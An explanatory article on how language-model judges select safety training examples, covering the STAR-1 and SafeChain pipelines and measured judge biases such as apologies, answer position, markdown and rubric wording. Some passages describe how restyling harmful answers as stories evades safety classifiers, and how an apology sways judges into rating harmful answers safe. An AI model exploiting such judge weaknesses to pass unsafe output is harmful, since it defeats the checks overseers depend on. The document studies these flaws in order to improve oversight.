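# Biases in safety training data selected by a language model judge

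## How does a language model judge select safety training examples?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers mostly do it by collecting prompts, pairing each with an acceptable answer, and training the model on the pairs. The examples do not have to be refusals. In 2026 Anthropic reported that training its model Claude on a small set of chats in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to zero in a test where it operates software tools on its own.

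Much of this training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Developers also use preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and one marked as better, and train the model towards the better one. Both methods require choosing which answers to train on. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* describes a standard method called rejection sampling, in which a reward model scores a batch of generated answers and the best become training data. The reward model is trained on human preferences to output a number for how good an answer is. Often a general-purpose language model following written instructions does the scoring instead. In either case, the judge is the model that scores the candidates, and the candidate pool is everything the developers generated or collected before selection.

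A judge scores examples before training, and its scores determine what the model will learn, whereas a grader labels the trained model's answers to test prompts. Researchers use the grader's labels to compute a safety rate (the share of answers to harmful prompts that the grader labels safe) or an attack success rate (the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer). Some studies use one model for both jobs, so a mistake it makes consistently will enter the training data and also go unnoticed in the test.

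Developers use judges mainly to save money and time. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes human safety data as costly and slow to collect and maintain. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* adds that feedback can go out of date when the safety policy changes. With a judge, the developer can edit the policy and rerun the scoring. Reasoning models take even more time and money to review because they write out a chain of reasoning before their answer. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls manual evaluation of such outputs prohibitively expensive at scale. At two minutes per example, one person would need about 1,365 hours to read a pool of 41,000.

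### The STAR-1 pipeline

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) document a selection of this kind in *STAR-1*, including the wording of the judge's instructions. To build a dataset of 1,000 examples for making reasoning models safer, they started with 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 public collections. Two of these, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, supplied about 84% of the prompts.

Much of the material was repetitive, so Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates in three passes, comparing shared runs of words, then word frequencies, then sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The same passes removed prompts too similar to the questions in later tests. This left 40,961 prompts, under 8% of the original number, before any model had scored them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then sorted the prompts into eight categories such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behaviour.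 Wang and colleagues set aside prompts that fitted no category, including harmless ones and some on which people disagree.

Each category has a short written policy with an objective and a few rules. The self-harm policy, for instance, requires the model to withhold instructions, respond with compassion and suggest a helpline. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received each prompt with the relevant policy. It was told to analyse the proposed answer, cite the passages that applied, and decide whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer. It was also told to treat the policy as its own memory, not as text from the user. The stored example contains the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy, so a model trained on it has to learn to recall the rules without seeing them.

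In one example from the dataset, a user asks for help finding out where witnesses live or work in order to harass or threaten them. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning restates the request, identifies the harassment policy, and cites its first section as grounds for refusing. It considers offering some redirection but rejects this because the request is directly about harassment. The three-sentence answer refuses, states that harassment and threats are harmful, and reminds the user to respect other people's privacy and safety.

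GPT-4o then acted as the judge. It received the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and the policy, and gave a score from 0 to 10 on three criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a 10 | What earns an 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety compliance | Fully safe and ethical, nothing misleading | Slightly risky wording, but no harm |
| Policy relevancy | Only the relevant rules, with their specific content | One or two unnecessary mentions of a rule |
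| Reasoning accuracy | Perfectly logical and in line with the answer | Mostly sound, with small gaps |

STAR-1 kept only the 2,368 examples (5.8% of the 40,961) that scored 10 on all three criteria. A balancing rule then removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained. Fine-tuning on these raised the safety rates of five reasoning models by an average of 40 percentage points. Llama-Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels text safe or unsafe, graded those tests, so the judge and the grader are different models.

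Only one of the rubric's three criteria measures safety. The other two measure how the reasoning cites policy and how coherent it is, so a completely safe answer is excluded if its reasoning mentions even one unnecessary rule. In a diagram from the version that Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at the AAAI conference, a user asks for a deceptive email to steal banking details, and a plain refusal scores 9, 7 and 8. That refusal would be excluded under the rule that every score must be 10. The safety criterion calls for responses that are "helpful, honest, and harmless", but none of its score descriptions mentions helpfulness, so a curt refusal can earn full marks for safety.

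### Other selection rules

To build SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues selected prompts, whereas STAR-1 selects individual examples. They took 50,000 harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and had a 70-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1 answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard labelled all five answers safe, then added one of the five at random to the dataset. About 40,000 prompts passed.

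This is more lenient than STAR-1's 5.8%, but the rule still rejects many prompts that the answering model answers safely only some of the time. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, and the five answers are independent, the prompt is kept with probability $p^5$. That is 77% when $p$ is 0.95, 33% when it is 0.8 and 3% when it is 0.5.

SafeChain also used Llama-Guard as its grader. Jiang and colleagues had checked it against human labels, and it matched the labels on 88.2% of 272 answers. They had started with 360 answers and dropped those that the human labellers marked as unsure, so the figure covers only the clearer three-quarters of cases.

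OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a reasoning model that generates answers with the relevant written policy, which OpenAI calls a specification, in its prompt. A reward model that also has access to the specification filters the answers, and OpenAI removes the specification from the prompt before fine-tuning. OpenAI presents the method as scalable because it needs no human-written answers. The same reward model later supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, which reinforces the trained model's own high-scoring answers, so any lasting fault in the reward model can affect the final system at both stages.

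The company still used such a filter for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that a "judge" reasoning model with access to the specification filters out fine-tuning examples with unsafe answers. As they describe it, the filter removes examples that violate the specification, whereas STAR-1's keeps only perfect ones. In a separate step, a reasoning model tests the finished model by grading its answers to about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic.

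Newer systems keep the basic design. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that is given the safety policy and writes several candidate answers, and a judge that discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. A separate model then rewrites the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it reads as general deliberation rather than recitation of a policy, so the training text differs slightly from the text the judge approved. Safety data make up 1.6% of that fine-tuning set. *STAR-S* (2026) uses a moderation model that checks for the same two faults. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model being trained writes the candidate answers itself, and a guard model decides which to accept.

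For preference pairs the judge has to supply a bad answer as well as a good one. In the simplest version a reward model scores several answers to one prompt, the highest becomes the "chosen" answer and the lowest the "rejected" one. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, ask a judge to score each candidate for harmfulness and form a pair only where two scores differ by more than a set threshold. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs by minimising

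$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. The quantity $r(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the model in training than under the reference model. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the model makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Not every project gives both kinds of data to a judge. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) filters preference pairs with a cost model, but for fine-tuning data it removes malformed answers and audits a sample from each category of harm.

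### What a score contains

A simple notation helps to separate the ways in which these procedures can go wrong. For example $i$ in the candidate pool, let

$$S_i = Q_i + B_i + E_i, \qquad \text{and keep } i \text{ if } S_i \ge \tau$$

$S_i$ is the judge's score and $\tau$ is the threshold. $Q_i$ is true quality, which we can take to be the average score that careful people would give under the same policy, though such a number probably doesn't exist for prompts on which people deeply disagree. $B_i$ is systematic bias, the part of the judge's error that recurs whenever an example has a certain feature, such as a formal tone or being written by a particular model. $E_i$ is random error, which changes between scoring runs and averages to zero.

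Repeated checks reduce random error but not bias. SafeChain's rule relies on checking five answers to the same prompt. If the judge misses one unsafe answer in ten at random, it would miss all five unsafe answers about once in 100,000 cases. But if it is bad at recognizing unsafe answers to that kind of prompt, it can miss all five for the same reason, and five checks protect hardly better than one.

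A strict threshold also magnifies bias. If half the examples in a pool have a feature unrelated to quality, and that feature adds half a standard deviation to scores that otherwise follow the same bell curve, then a filter that keeps the top 80% of the pool yields a training set in which 54% of the examples have the feature. A filter as strict as STAR-1's, which keeps 5.8%, raises the share to about 74%. This example is hypothetical, but whenever scores follow a bell curve, a stricter threshold increases the effect of a small, consistent advantage. Random error also lets in weak examples, but they don't share a particular fault, whereas bias makes one feature more common in the training set, and a model can learn it.

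Preference pairs are a little different because only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. A bias that shifts both scores equally cancels out, for example when the judge scores every answer about privacy too low. A bias towards one answer's style still affects the gap, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of many candidates tends to select answers that differ in the style the judge favours.

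Selection can also change the make-up of the training set when every score is correct. If good answers are rarer in one category of harm than in another, an accurate judge with a high threshold will remove a larger share of the first category. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some categories and sources had fewer high-scoring examples, so the final 1,000 examples in STAR-1 are not evenly spread even after balancing. SafeChain loses prompts on which the answering model is inconsistent, and would lose them even if Llama-Guard made no errors. Researchers can measure the combined effect of scoring errors and altered make-up against a random baseline of the same size drawn from the same pool, but that comparison alone cannot separate the two. The distinction matters because a more accurate judge reduces $B_i$ and $E_i$, but restoring the underrepresented categories requires a different selection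 rule or new examples.

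## What does the judge reward besides safety?

Researchers look for systematic bias by changing one feature of an answer without changing its meaning and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, did this with 11 judges from five model families, all dating from 2023 or 2024. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several models' answers were combined into 2,303 pairs, half of them about child sexual abuse material. Annotators chose the safer answer in each pair, and the judges did the same, with a tie as a third option.

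### Apologies and position

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then made five changes that they considered irrelevant to safety. They put the same apology in front of each answer, added a made-up authoritative source, or ended it with an offer of further help. They had a model reword the answer at greater length without adding information. They also swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

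The paper's first test pairs an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict is a tie. It measures the net win rate, which is the percentage of pairs that the altered copy wins minus the percentage that it loses. The paper's headline figure of 98% is GPT-4 Turbo's net win rate for apologetic copies, though the results table gives 97%. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic copy safer when nothing else separated the two, but this doesn't mean that an apology reverses 98% of its verdicts.

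The second test is closer to ordinary use. It compares answers from two different models, applies the change to every answer from one of them, and measures how many percentage points that model's win rate moves. An apology moved the win rate by at most 15 points, and the order of the answers moved it by up to 29.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Votes changed on rerun | Apology, near-identical pairs | Apology, two models | Position, two models |
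|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 4.2% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 0.3% | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | 0.7% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | 62% | 1.6% | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 0.5% | +39 | +1 | −12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 0.0% | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 0.1% | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 0.9% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
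| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 5.7% | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 3.1% | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 1.6% | +76 | +12 | −23 |

*Positive position figures mean that the judge favours the first answer, negative ones the second.*

The other three changes mattered less in the second test. Added length and the closing offer moved win rates by two points or less, and made-up sources lowered them by up to eight points. But the judges had in effect been told how to handle added length, because one of the two worked examples in their instructions counts a wordier version of the same answer as a tie.

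In the paper's example, the added apology says that the chatbot cannot respond, but ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory follow anyway. One could argue that the apology is relevant to safety because it softens the tweets a little. That seems too small an effect to justify a near-unanimous verdict, though, and on the same pairs Command R more often preferred the response without the apology.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also reran the judges at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word and so should give the same answer each time. GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its votes, but the changes largely cancelled out, and no model's overall win rate moved by as much as one point. This random error, $E_i$ in the earlier notation, is small compared with the effects of apology and position.

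The judges' agreement with the annotators ranged from 62% to 71%, and on self-harm it was below 60% for every judge. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions. The annotators had training and a detailed rubric, and were encouraged to pick the better-quality answer when two were equally safe, whereas the judges were told to call a tie.

Agreement with people was also a poor guide to robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often but strongly favoured answers that apologised, while Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement and apologies barely affected its judgments. If most of the safe answers in a labelled set apologise, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time, so a developer who validates it on that set can't detect this bias.

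GPT-4o, which favoured apologies by 13 points in the second test, also selected the STAR-1 examples. For STAR-1 it scored answers one at a time against a written policy, so position could not affect the scores, but nobody has measured how much an apology would. More recently, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects from tone. Adding text that changed only the tone barely affected the verdicts of most of its eight safety judges, though the two most affected changed about 2% of their correct verdicts.

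### Length, formatting and citations

A preference for long answers was among the first biases that researchers documented in language model judges, and it seems to have shrunk. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models available in April 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers labeled with expert preferences. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They used a single set of instructions, switched off the models' reasoning and did not test safety data. The correlation also doesn't control for quality, so it could miss a preference for length if the longer answers in the set were worse.

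Some widely used judges still favor an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of the time, and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both judges are in wide use. They were also among the most repeatable, with test-retest reliability of about 0.99, so rerunning them with the answers in the same order would not have revealed the bias. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094, so recent models can have the bias too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports position bias of at most 0.04 in all five of its judges, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on the model and the test.

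The same paper found a much larger effect from formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% on average. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to neutral. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and likewise concluded that they remain common in strong judges.

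Style can also hide harm from models built to detect it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 labelled answers as bullet points, as news or as a story. People who relabelled the rewritten answers gave almost exactly the original labels. But when the answers read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. The test had only 50 harmful answers, so each one accounts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier's increase therefore amounts to 12 answers, and the smaller differences mean little.

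The most detailed evidence on citations comes from science questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers' preferences with those of four open-weight judges on 12,249 pairs of answers from a collection called SciArena. Its statistical model separates the contributions of citation variety, citation count, length and content, though the results are correlations. When one answer's sources were more varied than the other's by one standard deviation, researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to prefer it, and the judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. Researchers were 3.5 points less likely to prefer an answer with more citations. The judges disagreed about citation count. Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, was 12.8 points less likely to prefer an answer with more citations, while two others showed no clear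 effect.

In a smaller set of 169 pairs, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each pair. The judges could not open the sources. Wrong but plausible publication years made every judge less favourable to the answer, and the effect was larger than that of impossible future years. Attaching links to the wrong titles reduced the judges' preference for the answer by only 2 to 4 points. The judges therefore react to damaged references, but not in proportion to how obvious the errors are. The STAR-1 rubric scores how well the reasoning cites the safety policy, but its judge was given the policy.

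The study also complicates the reassuring findings about length. On SciArena, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed no reliable preference. On the smaller set, three judges favoured length by 6 to 11 points per standard deviation, but the human experts favoured it by 21. A preference for length isn't always a mistake, since longer answers sometimes contain more of what people want. Length looks like a minor concern for current frontier judges on ordinary chat comparisons, but the evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about smaller open-weight judges, about formatting, or about position bias in judges that nobody has checked for it.

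### The wording of the rubric

A judge's verdicts also vary with its instructions. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) gave judges the same 520 labelled prompt-and-answer pairs from a financial safety dataset under three rubrics. Under the first, an answer is unsafe if it carries out a harmful behaviour; under the second, if it violates a stated policy; and under the third, if it helps an attacker achieve a malicious financial goal. Accuracy varied across the rubrics by only 1.35 percentage points for gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, but by 24.61 points for Llama Guard 3. With the policy rubric, Llama Guard 3 caught 84% of the unsafe answers but was right only 60% of the time overall. This implies that it rejected roughly three-quarters of the safe answers, which a developer using it as a filter would have lost.

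These rubrics differ in content as well as wording, so some variation is reasonable. Two other papers come closer to testing wording alone. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that moving the exceptions within a policy, without changing its meaning, altered 6% to 9% of verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the same model labelled more answers harmful when introduced as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than as a "senior AI safety evaluator". That paper relied mainly on one judge, and without human labels it can't show which version was more accurate.

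STAR-1 accepted fewer than 6% of its candidates. If a harmless rewording moved a similar 6% to 9% of examples across the cut-off, much of the selected set could change, and the developer would have no particular reason to prefer either version.

Judges can also respond too little to real changes in policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to classify user prompts as safe or unsafe under altered definitions. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. In their multilingual test set, the new definitions should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. The judges were about as accurate with the ordinary definition as with none.

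When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, the judges followed changes to the definitions more than twice as well. This suggests that the judges understood the definitions. They most likely did worse with the original labels because safety training had already given them a firm idea of what "unsafe" means.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports a more favourable result. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. But the two papers used different judges and policies, and a large number of changes doesn't show that the right verdicts changed, so I don't think either paper settles how well judges follow policies in general. One of the main attractions of using a judge is that a developer can edit the policy and rerun the scoring, but if the edit departs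 from what the judge learned in training, the rerun may return much the same examples.

### How strict selection magnifies a small bias

Most of these effects are modest when a judge makes a single decision, but a strict threshold magnifies them, as the earlier example of a filter like STAR-1's showed. A short formula gives the result for any bias and any threshold. Suppose that a pool contains two styles of answer, equally good and equally common, and that the judge adds $b$ standard deviations to the score of one of them. Assume also that the scores within each style follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. If $Q(x)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution above $x$, the favoured style's share of the selected examples is

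$$\text{share} = \frac{Q(\tau - b)}{Q(\tau) + Q(\tau - b)}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, measured in standard deviations from the average score of the other style.

Suppose $b = 0.5$. Keeping the top half of the pool requires a threshold of 0.25, which is passed by 60% of examples in the favoured style and 40% in the other. Keeping the top 5% requires a threshold of about 1.95, which is passed by 7.4% of examples in the favoured style and 2.6% in the other, so the favoured style now makes up 74% of the selected examples.

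| Bias, in standard deviations | Share of the top half | Share of the top 5% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 90% | 95% |

Half a standard deviation is not an extreme assumption. On the same bell-curve model, the favoured style would win about 64% of comparisons against an equally good answer in the other style. The largest apology effect in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's second test, 15 points, would take a model from 50% to 65%. The match is rough because it ignores ties and applies a result about pairs to individual scores.

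The growth from one column to the next depends on the normal distribution, which thins out faster and faster towards its ends. If high scores became rarer at a constant rate, as in an exponential distribution, the favoured style would have the same advantage at every high threshold. Real judges often give whole numbers with a fixed maximum, so their scores can't follow a normal distribution exactly. The table therefore only illustrates how a small preference can come to dominate a training set. A developer can check for this directly by comparing how common a style is before and after selection.

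### Does the bias reach the trained model?

A style that is over-represented in the training examples probably affects the model, but there is little direct evidence of this. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that ranked above GPT-4 on a benchmark scored by a language model, and attributed the ranking to the model's verbose, blandly polite answers. Its score fell by 96% when they rewrote the answers in a sarcastic tone, but by 13% when they instead put a significant factual error into each answer. This shows that training can produce a model whose style suits a judge very well, but it doesn't show that the style came from a judge selecting the training data.

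Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested the training step itself. They took answers to 50 general questions that GPT-4o had scored highly, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to introduce one of 11 features that might sway a judge, such as extra length, emotional language, references to authority or a factual error. If a rewritten answer scored 9 or less, GPT-4o tried again. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either the original answers or the highest-scoring biased answer to each question, and tested it on 92 other questions. GPT-4o and JudgeLM, a smaller model trained for evaluation, graded the results on a scale of 1 to 10.

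| Training data | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 general examples and 50 clean answers | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 general examples and 50 biased answers | 8.79 | 7.99 |

In the paper's table, the model trained on biased answers scores higher than the untrained baseline ("None (Pretrained Only)") with both graders. This contradicts the introduction, where Gao and colleagues write that training on biased data made the model worse than the original. The biased answers brought half as much improvement as the clean ones when GPT-4o was the grader, and slightly more than the clean ones when JudgeLM was. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both graders preferred the model trained on clean answers.

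The disadvantage also disappeared when the 50 answers were mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples, and the biased mixture scored marginally higher than the clean one with both graders. With only 92 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. Still, the result fits the idea that a bias matters more when the selected examples make up the whole training set, as in STAR-1, than when they are a small part of it.

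GPT-4o wrote the biased answers, decided which were good enough and graded the trained model, so any preference it has for its own style could affect all three steps. The factual errors are another difficulty because an answer with a mistake is worse as well as different in style. The results are quality scores, so they don't show whether the trained model wrote longer or more emotional answers, or cited more authorities.

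Gao and colleagues did not measure a safety rate or over-refusal, and a drop of 0.4 points in the quality of general answers doesn't indicate whether a model would help someone commit fraud. The effect of a favoured style on safety probably depends on which answers use it. If a judge prefers apologetic refusals to equally good plain ones, the trained model may simply apologise more. If the judge also accepts harmful answers because they apologise, as in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tweets example, the model could learn to apologise and then comply with harmful requests.

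## What is lost when many examples get the top score?

The formula for how strict selection magnifies a bias assumes that scores can rank every example in the pool. But most judges give whole numbers on a short scale, so a developer who wants the best 1,000 examples may find that 5,000 share the highest score. In this ceiling effect, examples of differing quality receive the same top score, so the developer has to choose among them at random or by another rule, such as topic.

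### Where scores bunch

If a good example gets the maximum score, an excellent one can't score higher, and whole-number scores can hide differences of less than a point. Top scores are also common because some judges are lenient and because the model writing the examples often receives much the same instructions as the judge. In STAR-1, for instance, DeepSeek-R1's prompt asked for the same policy citations that GPT-4o's rubric rewarded. This probably improves the examples, but it leaves less variation for the judge to measure.

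STAR-1 has two pools of examples with very different shares of perfect scores. In the pool with harmful prompts, only 5.8% of examples got full marks. To reduce over-refusal, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording, which DeepSeek-R1 then answered. GPT-4o scored these examples from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and 915 got a 5 on all three. Some later training runs used only 100 or 500 of the 915, and because their scores were identical, the scores couldn't be used to choose among them. It isn't clear why perfect scores were so much more common in the second pool, since its rubric had fewer levels and didn't ask for policy citations, and its requests were probably easier to answer well.

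*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports similar bunching in the scores for safety reasoning that several AI agents wrote together. A language model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5, and coherence averaged 4.96. If the scores were whole numbers, at least 96% of the examples received a 5 for coherence. On four of the five criteria, the average scores for this data and for a single model's output differed by less than a tenth of a point. The exception was faithfulness to the policy, which averaged 4.27 for this data and 3.85 for the single model's output.

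The problem affects preference pairs too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored answers from the Tülu preference data, which has a preferred and a rejected answer for each of 273,000 prompts. The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent.

Some judges bunch their scores more than others. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave several judges the same answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers 5 out of 5, while GPT-4o tended to give 4. On mathematical solutions, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two Qwen3 judges put most scores near 10, while two gpt-oss judges used much of the scale.

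How much is lost also depends on the pool of candidates. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores for high-quality reference translations and summaries with their scores for the output of real systems. Every judge's scores for the real output were lower on average and more spread out. If the candidates really are almost equally good, giving many of them the top score hides little difference between them.

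Scores can also bunch below the top. On a pool of 300,000 general training examples, *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) found that two of three judges gave mostly 3s on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scored up to about one level below the human average. Bunching at any score affects selection if the cut-off falls inside a large group of ties.

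Developers sometimes add ties themselves. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) groups scores from 1 to 10 into six classes, with 9 and 10 in the same class.

### The cost in quality

Suppose that a developer needs 2.5% of a pool, about the same share as STAR-1's final 1,000 examples. Assume also that scores would follow a bell curve if the scale had no maximum. The top share $x$ of the pool then has an average score, in standard deviations above the pool's mean, of

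$$i(x) = \frac{\varphi(z_x)}{x}$$

where $z_x$ is the cut-off that a share $x$ of the pool exceeds, and $\varphi(z_x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. If the scores rank everything, the selected examples average $i(0.025) = 2.34$. If 30% of the pool ties at the top and the choice among them is arbitrary, they average $i(0.30) = 1.16$, the same as the whole tied group. Selecting fewer examples wouldn't help, since a random tenth of the tied group is no better on average than a random half.

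Scores also contain error. Let $r$ be the score's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average gain in true quality is

$$\text{gain} = \sqrt{r}\; i(x)$$

measured in standard deviations of true quality. The square root of $r$ is the correlation between score and quality. At a reliability of 0.5, the gain is 1.65 without ties and 0.82 with 30% tied.

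| Share of the pool tied at the top | Average score of the selected 2.5% | Gain in quality, reliability 0.5 | Gain in quality, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 2.34 | 1.65 | 2.09 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.46 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

If 30% of the pool tied for the top score, selecting with even an error-free judge would gain only 1.16, less than selecting with a judge of reliability 0.5 gains without ties. A reliability of 0.5 may be too high an estimate, because it implies a correlation of 0.71 between the judge's scores and true quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.47 between a judge's scores and reference labels for chat answers, though ties account for some of the shortfall.

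Rerunning the judge doesn't measure this kind of reliability. A judge that always favours apologies will give much the same scores both times, so its bias can be mistaken for a real difference in quality between examples.

The formula also explains why the best-scored examples are usually worse than their scores suggest. An example gets an exceptional score partly because it is good and partly because the judge's error happened to raise its score, and a developer who takes the highest scores selects for both. At a reliability of 0.5, only half of the 2.34 standard deviations comes from quality. A second judge that was equally reliable but made unrelated errors would put the same examples at about 1.17, an effect called regression to the mean. The average score a judge gave the selected examples is therefore a poor measure of their quality, and the developer should have a different judge score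 them again.

One advantage of ties is that they limit how much selection magnifies a bias. In the earlier case, half the pool has a favoured style worth half a standard deviation. That style makes up about 77% of the top 2.5%, but only 64% of a random draw from the top 30%.

### STAR-1's three perfect scores

All 2,368 examples that passed STAR-1's filter had the same three scores, so the balancing step that cut them to 1,000 used no information about quality.

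The loss was probably modest. The examples with the top score made up the top 5.8% of the pool, which would average 2.00 on the bell-curve model. The top 2.4% under a complete ranking would average 2.35. Choosing arbitrarily among the ties therefore lost about 15% of the possible gain. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, because Wang and colleagues would have given up some quality for balance. The calculation is rough because it treats three scores as one continuous quantity.

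The loss is small because the rule required a perfect score on all three criteria, and 94% of the pool failed it. Combining three scores this way works a little like using a finer scale. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, about 39% of the pool would have scored 10 on any given criterion, and choosing at random from that group would have lost more than half of the possible gain. If the criteria largely measure the same thing, fewer examples would have scored 10 on each, and the second and third scores would have added less. The rule also rejects an example with two tens and a nine, even when the nine is a scoring error.

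### Lenient and harsh judges

A lenient judge gives more examples the top score, including more bad ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges on 600 difficult questions. Each judge saw a question, a proposed answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the proposed answer was right. Accuracy averaged 96.5%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer.

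Leniency is the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances, not the share of wrong answers it accepts. It was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long one containing principles and worked examples. Between models, it ranged from 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 214 errors in 3,600 verdicts, and about 208 of them were wrong acceptances. GPT-5.6 Terra made 158 errors, and about 65 were wrong acceptances. A Gemini model wrote the answers, so some of Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may be bias towards a related model's answers.

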